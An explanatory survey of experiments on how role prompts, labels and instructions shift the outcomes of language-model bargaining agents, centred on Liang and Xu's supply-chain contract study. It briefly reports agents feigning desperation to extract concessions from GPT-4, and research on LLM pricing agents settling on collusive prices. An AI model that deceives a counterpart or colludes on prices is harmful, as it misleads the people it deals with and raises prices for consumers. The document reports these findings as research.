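# How role prompts and prompt wording change the way language-model agents bargain

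## Bargaining agents, their prompts and how outcomes are measured

A language model is a program that continues a text with words that could plausibly follow. Researchers and companies now use such models as agents that bargain for one side of a deal. They give the model a role prompt, a text that assigns it a side, such as the buyer of a used bicycle, and gives it information and a goal. The model then trades offers with a counterpart, which may be another model, a simpler program or a person. Because people write role prompts in ordinary language, two experimenters can describe the same deal in different words, and their agents may then strike different bargains. Any single result therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the wording.

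Firms and consumers have begun to delegate real negotiations to AI. Walmart has used bots from Pactum, a negotiation-software company, to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to a claim on Pactum's website repeated in Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). CarEdge, a $50-a-month service whose agent haggles with car dealers, has about 2,500 users, according to its founder in KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents trading the belongings of 69 company employees closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Published comparisons of models could help people choose an agent for such work, but they often rely on a single prompt per role. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann,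 Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, all with the same prompt template. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine models using one prompt design for buyers and one for sellers. Sharing a prompt lets the models be compared under the same conditions, but it doesn't show whether the same model would win under a different prompt.

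### How a language model becomes an agent

The role prompt usually sits in the system prompt, which the model receives before anything else and which stays in force for the whole game. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) built their seller's prompt from six parts. The first gives the agent an identity ("You are an agent who wants to sell an item to a buyer"). The second sets its objective, to get the highest possible price, and tells it to be strategic, aggressive and patient. The third gives it private information, the lowest price it may accept, and the fourth is a set of rules stating that this minimum is absolute. The last two require the agent to write down its strategy before each message and to put the message in a fixed form.

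Deng and colleagues call this light prompting, but they had revised the prompt in response to the agents' behavior. In earlier versions, the agents sometimes treated the minimum price as a target and compromised on it, so the experimenters repeated the rule until the agents almost stopped doing this. Bergemann and colleagues went further and advised their agents to open with an aggressive offer, then make smaller and smaller concessions. They later found that their best-performing model opened far above cost and conceded in measured steps. Every model had received the same advice, so this pattern may partly show which model followed it best.

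On each turn, a controlling program sends the model its prompt and the history of offers and messages, and the model replies. The program must then turn the reply into a move, which is difficult because a price mentioned in conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Deng and colleagues allow only five types of reply (offer, accept, reject, counteroffer, end the conversation). In Bergemann and colleagues' system, the model uses structured commands to make and answer offers, and sends its chat separately. Zhu and colleagues let the agents talk freely and use another model, GPT-4o, to extract the latest price and judge whether the buyer has accepted. Free talk is the closest to real haggling, but if GPT-4o misreads a message, the error is recorded as a move.

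The same prompts can produce different games. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, and the program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a single pick can change the course of a negotiation. Deng and colleagues report two games in which the item cost the seller $1,000 and was worth $1,100 to the buyer. Both began with the same seven moves: the seller asked for $2,000, came down to $1,500 after a refusal, turned down $1,000, and answered a bid of $1,050 with $1,200. In one game the buyer refused again, the seller came down to $1,100, and the buyer accepted. In the other the buyer ended the conversation, and neither side gained anything.

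For this reason, experimenters repeat each game. Deng and colleagues ran ten conversations for each of 100 combinations of cost and value. For each combination where trade could benefit both sides, the agents reached a deal in at least seven of the ten conversations. Seven deals in ten games are consistent with a long-run deal rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% (a 95% exact binomial interval), so an increase from seven to nine after a prompt change would be weak evidence that the prompt had an effect.

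### Three games

In the alternating-offers game, a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price for one item. The player who receives an offer can accept it, answer with another price or walk away. Acceptance ends the game at that price. If someone walks away, or the players reach a limit on the number of rounds, there is no trade and neither side gains anything. Usually each side knows only its own price limit. The seller names the first price in the experiments of Deng and colleagues and of Bergemann and colleagues, while the buyer does so in those of Zhu and colleagues.

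The order matters even in theory. Suppose that both sides know the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v, and that delay hurts: a gain one round later is worth only a fraction of the same gain now, s for the seller and b for the buyer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that rational players then have one reasonable outcome, which Deng and colleagues write, for a seller who moves first, as

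p = c + (v − c) × (1 − b) / (1 − sb).

With a cost of 60, a value of 100 and both fractions at 0.9, the price is about 81, and the seller gets 53% of the gain, more than half only because it makes the first offer. The formula does not include the item's name, the currency or the tone of the messages.

The ultimatum game reduces alternating offers to a single offer. A proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, both receive their parts; if the responder refuses, both receive nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer next to nothing. People, however, reject lopsided splits even though they then receive nothing. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) cites Güth and colleagues (1982) for this finding and builds it into a bargaining agent. The agent's offers start at 37% of the sum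 for a human opponent and at 26% for another agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and they make no offers. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but both players score less if both defect than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly with no known last round, cooperating can score higher overall, because each can punish a defection later. The usual summary is the cooperation rate, the fraction of all choices that were "cooperate". The game is useful for testing prompts because four pairs of numbers define it completely, so an experimenter can rewrite everything around them without changing the payoffs.

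### Measuring a deal

If a good costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, a deal creates a total gain, or surplus, of 100 − 60 = 40. At a price of 75, the buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 15, so the buyer's share is 25/40, or 62.5%, and the seller's is 37.5%. As *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) notes, any agreement in this kind of game realises the whole surplus. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split it.

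Papers report the split in several ways, most of which can be converted into a buyer share. Deng and colleagues use a "normalized price bias", the seller's share minus one half, which is −0.125 in the example. *Used Car Salesbots?* subtracts the buyer's gain from the seller's, which gives −10. Zhu and colleagues measure the discount from the retail price, which can't be converted into a buyer share because their buyers have a budget but no stated value for the product.

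The agreement rate is the fraction of games that end in a deal. Efficiency is the surplus the agents realised divided by the surplus they could have realised, counting failed deals as zero. Suppose one pair could gain 100 from trading and another pair 10, and only the first pair makes a deal. The agreement rate is 50%, but efficiency is 100/110, or 91%. In practice the two measures are often close. Deng and colleagues found an agreement rate of 91.8% and an efficiency of 92.7% where trade was worthwhile. The measures differ more when the deals that fail are mostly those with small surpluses, or when delay reduces the gain.

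If a good is worth less to the buyer than it costs the seller, any price leaves at least one side with a loss, so a high agreement rate is a bad result. Bergemann and colleagues report such games separately because a third of the 600 listings in their tournament are of this kind.

Buyer share should also be reported with the agreement rate, because experimenters usually compute it over agreed deals only, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does for supply-chain contracts. For example, two buyers might each play ten games over the good above. One closes all ten at a price of 80, for a buyer share of 50% and a total gain of 200. The other holds out for a lower price and closes six at 70, for a buyer share of 75% and a total gain of 180. A prompt that makes a buyer tougher can thus raise its share but lower its earnings. Zhu and colleagues found something similar among sellers. GPT-4o-mini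 had the highest profit rate per sale but completed too few sales to earn a high total profit.

These figures also depend on who plays whom. In self-play, the same model plays both sides, in two separate conversations with a prompt for each. In cross-play, different models play each other. The tournament of Bergemann and colleagues includes both, pairing each of five models as buyer with each of the five as seller, so five of the 25 pairings are self-play. Cross-play is the natural way to test which model bargains better, but its scores reflect the pairing more than the individual model. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) collected more than 80,000 games among 13 models and found that how well a model does depends strongly on which model it faces, with none of them best throughout. In self-play, if the buyer still takes well over half of the surplus, a difference between models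 cannot be the reason.

### Four kinds of prompt change

An experimenter can alter a prompt in four ways, which differ in how a rational player should respond. A rational player here is one that pursues only its stated payoffs.

| What changes | Example | Should a rational player's moves change? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are the seller" replaces "You are the buyer" | Yes |
| Instructions about goals or manner | "You are a busy agent, and you want to close the deal quickly" (Deng and colleagues) | Yes, if the goal changes; manner alone gives little reason |
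| Framing of fixed payoffs | The prisoner's dilemma becomes a story about two shops setting prices, with the same scores | No, with an exception for some games |
| Surface wording or format | "Purchaser" replaces "buyer", or the payoffs move from a sentence into a table | No |

Changes of framing and surface wording are payoff-preserving, meaning that they leave the players, moves, information and stated payoffs unchanged. A synonym gives a rational player no reason to offer a different price. If a model's offers still shift by more than random sampling can explain, the experimenter has learned something about how the model responds to prompts, but nothing new about the game. Shapira and colleagues give an example of framing within a negotiation. One partner proposes a 40–60 split and justifies it either by the other side's expertise or by the resources the proposer has already invested.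 The other side may react differently to the two justifications, even though the split is the same. An experimenter can vary the framing in a prompt in the same way.

As an exception, framing can justifiably influence a rational player in games with more than one reasonable outcome. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other player to do, and a player described as a "partner" may be more likely to cooperate than one described as a "rival". In a single round, the description should make no difference, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does.

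Some instructions change an agent's goal, and others don't. The "busy agent" sentence includes an instruction to settle even for a slightly worse price, which replaces one goal with another, so an agent that concedes sooner is doing as it was told. An instruction to be polite should change the agent's messages but not its limits, although the price may still move if the counterpart responds to courtesy. The word "aggressive" gives a seller no new information about its payoffs if its goal is already the highest possible price. If the seller's offers still rise, the word may have suggested a tactic, or the agent may simply be playing an aggressive character.

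A change of role is the hardest change to interpret because it alters several things at once. Turning a buyer into a seller reverses the goal, swaps the private number and often hands over the first move, all of which should change how a rational player bargains. It also changes the label and whatever the model associates with it from training, such as how sellers talk, which should not matter. In the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, the seller always posts the opening price, and they warn that this alone may favour the seller through anchoring, the influence of a first figure on later offers. A gap between buyers and sellers could therefore come from their positions in the game, the wording of the prompts or the model, even when the experimenter gives both sides equally careful prompts.

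## Testing whether a role advantage comes from the position, the prompt or the model

Suppose the buyers in an experiment take 60% of the surplus on average. Their advantage may come from their position (private information, the first offer or greater patience), the word "buyer", other text in the role prompt (such as a tip that only the buyers received), or a model that bargains better than the sellers' model. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter changes one of the four factors, holds the other three fixed and checks whether the advantage changes.

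| Possible source | What to change | What to leave alone | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Give the private information, the first offer or the greater patience to the other side | Labels, wording, models | The larger share moves with the position |
| Label | Exchange "buyer" and "seller", or use neutral names | Payoffs, information, order of offers, models | The larger share moves with the word, or the gap shrinks under neutral names |
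| Other role text | Give both sides the same sentences, except for facts that must differ | Positions, labels, models | The gap shrinks |
| Model | Exchange the models between the two sides | Both role prompts | The larger share moves with the model |

Swapping the models is the easiest of these tests, because neither prompt changes. In self-play, the same model plays both roles, so a persistent gap between the roles must start from some difference in the set-up. The model can still affect the size of that gap. If one model's buyers average 40% and another's average 70% under the same prompts, the two models are responding differently to the same set-up.

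Swapping the labels takes more care, because a prompt is incoherent if it calls an agent "the seller" but makes it pay for the goods. The experimenter can avoid this by describing the deal as a division in which one player earns the payment minus 2,400 and the other earns 4,561 minus the payment. Either player can then carry either label, or both can have neutral names such as "Player A" and "Player B". If the gap shrinks under neutral names, "buyer" may have raised one side's demands or "seller" may have lowered the other's, and labelling only one side would show which.

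Suppose the player with the private information gets a 60% share when called "buyer" and 54% when called "seller". Being called "buyer" rather than "seller" adds 6 percentage points. The player's average share across both labels is 57%, and the 7 points above an even split come from its position and any text that still differs. This average would hide a label effect that occurs in only one position, so it is safest to test every combination of position and label.

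Swapping the agents' positions requires some change to the prompts, because a sentence about who knows what has to move from one prompt to the other. The experimenter can at least keep that sentence's wording the same in both.

### A contract over quantity and payment

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut, is a good case for applying these tests because it prints both role prompts in full. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models. They used a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

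The seller makes a product at a cost of 30 per unit, and the buyer is a retailer who resells it at 60. The two agents bargain over the quantity q and the total payment T. Customer demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of either 80 (high demand) or 40 (low demand). The buyer knows which mean applies, while the seller knows only that each is equally likely. The agents alternate offers for at most ten rounds.

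Take a high-demand buyer that orders 80 units for 3,400. The buyer can't sell more than it ordered, and demand falls below 80 half of the time, so expected sales are lower than 80:

expected sales = 80 − 10 × 0.399 = 76.01 units

expected revenue = 60 × 76.01 ≈ 4,561

buyer's gain = 4,561 − 3,400 = 1,161

seller's gain = 3,400 − 30 × 80 = 1,000

The surplus is $2,161, of which the buyer gets $1,161, or about 54%. The payment is $42.50 per unit, and each extra dollar per unit moves $80, or 3.7 percentage points of the surplus, from the buyer to the seller.

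In the single-item games described earlier, every deal realised the whole surplus. Here the agents can also waste some of it by choosing the wrong quantity. The best order for a high-demand buyer is 80 units, and at 60 units the surplus falls to about 1,795. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, which suits neither type of buyer because it is almost exactly halfway between their ideal orders.

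Each agent also has a patience number, which works like the fractions s and b in Rubinstein's formula. If both numbers are 0.9 and the agents sign the contract above in round three, each gain is multiplied by 0.9 twice, which leaves the buyer with 940 and the seller with 810. Liang and Xu used four pairs of patience numbers, including one in which both agents had 0.9. The buyer was less patient in two pairs (0.7 against 0.9 and 0.4 against 0.9) and more patient in one (0.9 against 0.4). They crossed the four pairs with the two demand types and with who proposes first, which gives 16 conditions, and ran each 15 times per model.

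Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from what it observes. Feng, Lai and Lu had derived this equilibrium for games in which the seller opens in *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (2015), and Liang and Xu derived a version for games in which the buyer opens. Averaged over the 16 conditions, the buyer receives 45.2% of the surplus in equilibrium, mainly because the buyer is more often the impatient side. An even split is therefore not the neutral result in this design. Rational agents would also settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The language-model agents took about three, although they reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus.

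### What the two role prompts contain

The buyer's prompt has a section headed "YOUR PRIVATE ADVANTAGE", with a reminder that the buyer knows its own demand type. The matching section in the seller's prompt is headed "YOUR INFORMATION DISADVANTAGE", with an instruction to infer the buyer's type from its behaviour. The difference in information is part of the game, but an experimenter could remove the words "advantage" and "disadvantage" by replacing both headings with "What you know", without changing any payoffs. A model might take "disadvantage" as a reason to settle for less, or equally as a warning to be careful and hold out for more. Finding out which, if either, happens would require comparing results with and without the original headings.

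Both prompts also contain the line "The proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder". The line doesn't favour buyers or sellers on average, because the two roles take turns proposing, but it gives the agents a conclusion they could otherwise have worked out or rejected. It can also be false. Suppose both sides know the demand type and both have a patience of 0.9. A refusal in round ten leaves everyone with nothing, so whoever proposes in that round could claim the whole surplus. The round-nine proposer would then have to concede 90% and could keep only 10%. Repeating this reasoning back to round one leaves the first proposer with about 34%. The line fits a game with no last round, which the benchmark's formulas also assume and in which the first proposer would get about 53%. Since each role opens half of the negotiations, the difference should roughly cancel out in the average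 buyer share.

The prompts also differ in less visible ways. The seller must fill in an extra field for its belief about the buyer. Its prompt also has a communication section, with a note that the buyer can read its messages but not its reasoning and a suggestion to use messages to "negotiate, probe, or justify". The buyer's prompt, as printed, has no such section. Liang and Xu describe the two prompts as role-specific but structurally symmetric, which is fair for the general layout but not for the individual sentences. Some of the extra text might help the seller, so the wording as a whole does not necessarily favour the buyer.

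Liang and Xu ran seven extensions of the main experiment, and they describe none that removes these headings or the line about proposers. For the version without discounting, they list every deleted sentence in the appendix and state that all other content is identical, so the headings and the line stayed in. For the version without free text, they held all other features constant. The other five extensions changed the patience numbers, the amount of reasoning, the retail price, the seller's prior belief and the size of the model.

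This experiment therefore does not test "other role text" as a source of the advantage. It also does not test the label, because the agents were always called "buyer" and "seller". The missing test would be fairly small. With nine models each playing 15 negotiations in each of four conditions at a single patience setting, it would need 540 negotiations, as many as the extension without discounting.

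### One model on both sides

In self-play, the buyer share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, it ranged from 53% for the baseline to 91% for the flagship, Qwen3-Max. In the contract worked out above, a buyer with a 91% share pays about 32 per unit when the seller's cost is 30.

All nine models received the same pair of prompts, so the spread shows that the models respond differently to the same combination of position, label and text. The spread is also evidence against the idea that the word "buyer" strengthens every model's buyers equally, because an equal effect could not produce shares of both 40% and 70%. Liang and Xu limit the shares to "a common prompting regime" and do not call them intrinsic biases.

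The design tests parts of the position, including who proposes first. Buyers took 54.1% when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second. This 1.3-point difference is smaller than the benchmark's prediction of about four points, so making the first offer explains little of the split here.

Patience mattered more, though much less than theory predicts.

| Patience (buyer, seller) | Buyer share, language-model agents | Buyer share, benchmark |
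|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 70.9% | 91.4% |

Lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share barely changed. The agents responded only when one side became very impatient, and even then they stayed closer to an even split than rational players would. When agents respond less to the stated payoffs, prompt wording and differences between models can have more influence on the outcome.

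Part of the buyer's position is its private information, which Liang and Xu never gave to the seller or made public. They did vary what the seller believed. In the condition with an impatient buyer and a patient seller, they told the seller that the chance of high demand was 30%, 50% or 70%. A seller that expects high demand should ask for more, and the average buyer share fell from 44.2% to 40.2% to 37.1%. The fall came from OpenAI's and Google's models. With the Qwen models, the buyer kept about 70% at every level, although the benchmark leaves an impatient buyer with very little in this condition. The split between two Qwen agents therefore hardly depends on the strength of their positions.

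### Different models on each side

Self-play can't show whether Qwen3-Max is a strong buyer or a weak seller, because its buyer is only paired with its own seller. Liang and Xu therefore ran 1,440 more negotiations under the same 16 conditions, pairing the three flagships with each other in both roles. All of these negotiations ended in a deal. The table combines the results with those from self-play, which lie on the diagonal, and adds simple averages.

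| Buyer share when the seller is | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% | 78.9% |
| Average | 49.1% | 62.4% | 70.6% | 60.7% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max gets 91% of the surplus when the seller is also Qwen3-Max, but only about 60% when the seller is another company's model. As a seller, it does badly against every buyer and keeps an average of only 27% against the other two flagships. The averages give a rough estimate of how much each side contributes to the self-play result. The buyer's share of 91.4% is 30.7 points above the table's average. Having Qwen3-Max as the seller adds 18.2 of those points, having it as the buyer adds 9.9, and the remaining 2.6 come from the particular pairing. By this estimate, about 60% of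 the buyer's apparent strength in self-play comes from the seller's weakness.

Qwen3-Max isn't a weak buyer, though. Liang and Xu single out Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in cross-play, where it has the highest average as a buyer, 66.7% compared with 60.2% for Qwen3-Max. But Gemini's average includes games against Qwen's seller, the easiest opponent of the three, which Qwen's buyer never faced in cross-play. Against the same seller, Qwen's buyer takes more than Gemini's every time: 59% to 54% with GPT-5.2 as the seller, 61% to 54% with Gemini-3-Pro, and 91% to 79% with Qwen3-Max. The five-point gap with GPT-5.2 could be chance, but the ranking by cross-play average is still misleading. A fair ranking of buyers needs every buyer to face the same set of sellers, including its own model.

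Other measurements are also consistent with Qwen3-Max being a soft seller. When it sold to another flagship model, deals closed after 2.2 to 2.4 rounds, compared with 4.1 to 4.7 rounds when the other two flagships sold to it. According to Liang and Xu, it tends to respond as a seller with passive counteroffers that add a margin to its cost. It also settled on worse quantities when selling, so these negotiations realised 92% to 94% of the possible surplus, compared with at least 98% when it was the buyer.

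A similar role swap between two models from the same company tests the effect of capability while holding the provider constant. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, did better in both roles. The buyer got 35.2% when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 52.3% when GPT-5.2 was the buyer.

Because the prompts stayed the same, the model swap isolates the model's contribution, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-Max sells so badly. The model may concede too easily in any seller's position, or it may react strongly to the seller's label or to the heading about its disadvantage. An arm with equalised text would separate these possibilities. Qwen3-Max in self-play would be a useful first comparison because its results have the most room to change.

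### Removing free text and discounting

In one extension, Liang and Xu removed the agents' free-text messages, so the agents could exchange only numbers and acceptances or rejections. In another, they deleted every mention of patience from the prompt and stopped discounting the payoffs. The natural baseline for the second extension is the negotiations in which both sides had a patience of 0.9. The figures below are buyer shares in self-play. For the condition without free text, they are simple averages of the published results for each model.

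| Provider | Main experiment | No free text | Both patience numbers 0.9 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 52% | 32% | 40% |
| Google | 50% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% | 67% | 70% | 73% |

Liang and Xu write that the order of the three providers persists both without discounting and without free text. Their results support this for discounting. Without free text, Qwen still leads, but OpenAI's average rises above Google's. The order does hold there among the flagship models alone, with OpenAI's at 40.5%, Google's at 50.2% and Qwen's at 91.0%.

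The reversal comes mostly from one weak model, GPT-4o-mini, whose buyer share rose from 39.8% to 64.1% when the messages were removed. Without this model, OpenAI and Google would tie at about 46%. Buyer share is also least meaningful for GPT-4o-mini, because more than a third of its agreements in the main experiment left one side with a loss. A few loss-making deals can shift an average a lot. In one that Liang and Xu print, a low-demand buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about 2,161. The buyer lost 239 and the seller gained 1,200, for a buyer share of −25%.

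Removing messages also changed the split for models other than GPT-4o-mini. The share won by GPT-5-mini's buyers rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the buyers of Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro lost about five and four points. Messages therefore affect the split for at least four models, even though the average over all nine hardly moved (53.5% with messages, 54.8% without) because the shifts have opposite signs. Qwen3-Max stayed at 91% without messages, so its sellers evidently give the surplus away through the prices they offer.

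Removing the discounting mainly slowed the agents, which took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4 and realised the same proportion of the surplus. OpenAI's rise from 32% to 40% again came almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini, which went from 20% to 45%. This extension changed the payoffs, because delay no longer reduced them. It is closer to the prompts of commercial systems, which, as Liang and Xu point out, rarely tell an agent in numbers how much it loses by waiting.

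A further extension raised the retail price from 60 to 120 for OpenAI's three models, which tripled the margin. In the standard theory with full information, a larger surplus should not change each side's percentage share. But the average buyer share rose from 39.9% to 52.7%, with GPT-4o-mini going from 39.8% to 67.1% and GPT-5.2 almost unchanged. On average, the three models went from favouring sellers at a retail price of 60 to slightly favouring buyers at 120. Telling GPT-5.2 to reason more or less before each move had no clear effect on the split, which stayed between 36.5% and 41.4%.

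### Patience as part of the position and part of the prompt

Liang and Xu call the patience numbers the strongest driver of the split, with 90% of the explained variance. They related buyer share to patience, the buyer's demand type, who proposes first and the model's capability tier. Together these four factors account for 15.4% of the variation across 1,998 agreements. Patience alone accounts for 13.8%, which is about 90% of what the four factors explain. The other 85% or so of the variation comes partly from differences between providers, which were not one of the four factors, and partly from differences between repeated runs of the same negotiation.

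Patience is also hard to assign to one of the four sources. In the theory it is part of the position, because an impatient player loses more by waiting, but in a deployed agent it is a number someone types into a prompt. A firm may lose little from a slow negotiation and still tell its agent that the firm loses a lot by waiting. Liang and Xu tested whether a firm can gain from such a mismatch. They fixed the counterpart's patience at 0.9, set the agent's to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and computed what the firm would earn if its true patience were 0.9.

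Prompts that stated the firm's true patience gave sellers the best average result with all nine models, but gave buyers the best result with only four. As buyers, the other five models earned more when their prompts understated the firm's patience. The gains reached 278 for GPT-4o-mini and 234 for GPT-5-mini, compared with a surplus of about 2,161 when demand is high and 961 when it is low. This is unexpected because, in theory, appearing impatient should weaken a buyer. Liang and Xu attribute the gains to better terms, quicker deals or more frequent agreement, depending on the model.

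The test's average gains (75 for buyers and 18 for sellers) are difficult to use. Liang and Xu define the gain as the best of the three settings minus the honest one, so it can never be negative, and noise across fifteen games per setting would produce some apparent gain even if the patience value had no effect. Their separate permutation test, which shuffles the patience values among the games, rejects the possibility of no effect but doesn't correct the size of the gain. A firm would need to run new negotiations to find out how much its chosen setting earns.

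The other difficulty is that both role prompts contain both patience numbers, so when the experimenters lowered the buyer's number, the seller could read the new value too. A firm can write its own agent's prompt but not its counterpart's, and Liang and Xu note that they did not test undisclosed patience. To isolate the instruction's effect, an experimenter would change the buyer's number only in the buyer's prompt and compute the payoffs from the true value. If the buyer's share still changed, the buyer's own behaviour would be the cause.

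### Other evidence on buyers and sellers

According to Liang and Xu, Hasija and Castillo found in *When Anchors Sink Suppliers* (2025) that agents in the buyer role outperform agents in the supplier role through anchoring. This can't hold for every model, since buyers got less than half of the surplus with four of the nine models in the self-play results above. Comparing buyer agents with supplier agents also changes the position, the label and the text at once, unless the experimenter adds swaps like those described here. Anchoring explains how an agent gains an advantage, but not why the agent anchors. It may open with an extreme price because it moves first, because the word "buyer" suggests hard haggling or because its prompt recommends it.

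Both buyers and sellers can use anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, instructed seller agents to anchor and found that anchoring influences language models much as it influences people. They also cite earlier simulations in which buyers used an anchor to push the price down. If both roles can profit from an extreme opening offer, anchoring gives buyers an advantage only if they open more boldly or sellers give way more easily.

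Liang and Xu's negotiations give no clear sign that a buyer's opening offer influences the final payment more than a seller's does. The correlation between the first proposed payment and the final one was 0.86 when buyers opened and 0.38 when sellers did, but most of that difference comes from buyers knowing the demand rather than from persuasion. High-demand buyers open and end with large orders, and low-demand buyers open and end with small ones, so their openings correlate with the results. A seller that doesn't know the demand can't tailor its opening in this way. Among high-demand buyers alone, the correlation was 0.69 when the buyer opened and 0.73 when the seller did. Among low-demand buyers, it was 0.63 and 0.48.

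Even these figures can't show that opening offers cause results, because a tough agent tends to bargain hard from the first offer to the last. An experimenter could test this by scripting the first offer so that the buyer claims 80% of the surplus in half of the games and the seller does in the other half. If buyers still took more overall, bold opening offers could not fully explain their advantage.

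Liu and Ning's *Make Your Chatbot Price Like You Do* (2025) bears more directly on the wording. According to Liang and Xu's one-sentence summary, it finds that framing the role and the relationship in the prompt shifts how language models divide the surplus between the parties of a supply chain. Changing this framing while keeping the contract and its payoffs fixed would isolate the effect of the text, which Liang and Xu's experiment does not test. Role framing and relationship framing need separate experimental arms. Role framing may involve the label itself, while framing the relationship as, for instance, a long partnership may lead an agent to expect future deals and concede something now to secure them. Such a concession could be rational, and to rule it out, the prompt would have to state that the parties will never trade again.

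Researchers can use GLEE, the collection of games by Shapira and colleagues, to test several parts of the position separately. The games vary in whether the players know each other's cost of delay, whether they know when the game will end, and whether they may use free language or only structured messages. In one family of games, two co-owners, Alice and Bob, take turns proposing how to divide the proceeds from selling their startup. Neither player is labeled a buyer or seller, so those labels can't cause a gap between them. But Alice always makes the first offer, so researchers would have to swap the names in half of the games before they could rule out an effect of the name.

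In each setting of their comparison with people, the human participants either outperformed all the language models or did worse than all of them, depending on the game and the role. An experimenter who tested people and models only as sellers could therefore report that people bargain better than every model, when testing them as buyers could have shown the opposite. A person who takes a role receives its position, label and instructions together, so the comparison doesn't identify which of these mattered.

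## Testing instructions about goals, tactics and personality

A sentence such as "maximise your owner's profit" or "be friendly but firm" tells an agent what to want or how to behave. If the agent bargains differently when an experimenter adds the sentence, it may simply be following the instruction. An experiment is more informative if it also measures how large the change is, whether it goes in the intended direction, and whether the agent's side ends up with more. These need to be checked separately, because a seller told to "be aggressive" may open with a higher price and still earn less if more buyers walk away.

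### Adding or deleting one sentence

The comparison starts from a baseline prompt without the instruction. For example, to test the advice on opening offers and concessions that Bergemann and colleagues gave all their agents, an experimenter would delete it, run the games again, and then restore one piece at a time to see which one changes the price. One version should include an irrelevant sentence of about the same length as the instruction, in case a longer prompt changes the model's behavior regardless of its content.

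Deleting an instruction often doesn't remove the goal, because other parts of the prompt still imply it. If researchers delete "maximise profit", the agent may still read that it is a sales agent and that its "profit" is the price minus the cost.

The counterpart should keep the same model and prompt throughout, or be a fixed program. If an experimenter instead runs self-play and adds "be aggressive" to both prompts, both agents may push harder, so that the average price stays the same but more negotiations fail. Someone who looked only at the price would conclude that the instruction had no effect.

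The experimenter also has to check that the agent followed the instruction, using a measure that is separate from its earnings.

| Instruction | Sign that the agent followed it | Sign that it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate aggressively | More extreme first offer, smaller concessions | Higher average gain over all games, failed ones included |
| Be warm | More thanks and questions in the messages | Higher average gain over all games, failed ones included |
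| Do not break the contract | Fewer breaches | Higher earnings over the life of the contract |
| Add clauses for unexpected events | More such clauses | Contracts that both sides can keep more often |

Unless researchers check whether the agent followed the instruction, they can't tell how to interpret a null result. The agent may have ignored the instruction, in which case clearer wording might work, or it may have followed the instruction and the behaviour made no difference to the deal.

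### Early results on tactics, prices and traits

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an open-source platform on which language-model agents bargain with each other. In its best-known result, agents that pretended to be desperate improved their payoffs by about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. The plea contained no information about the payoffs, so the gain depended on GPT-4 giving way to it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test would have to be rerun to see whether the figure holds for newer models.

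Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied agents that set prices for competing firms. All of their prompts made long-run profit the top priority, but agents warned not to undermine profitability settled on higher prices than agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Both instructions are ordinary business advice and leave the goal unchanged, yet an experimenter who included either one as harmless background would have changed the prices the agents settled on.

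Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, assigned their agents personalities by writing the five broad traits psychologists use, including agreeableness and openness, into the prompts. They associated low agreeableness and low openness with more narrowly rational play. Trait prompts like these reflect one research team's idea of how an agreeable or disagreeable negotiator sounds. A later project instead collected prompts from hundreds of people and then measured the personality in them.

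### Warmth and dominance in a competition of prompts

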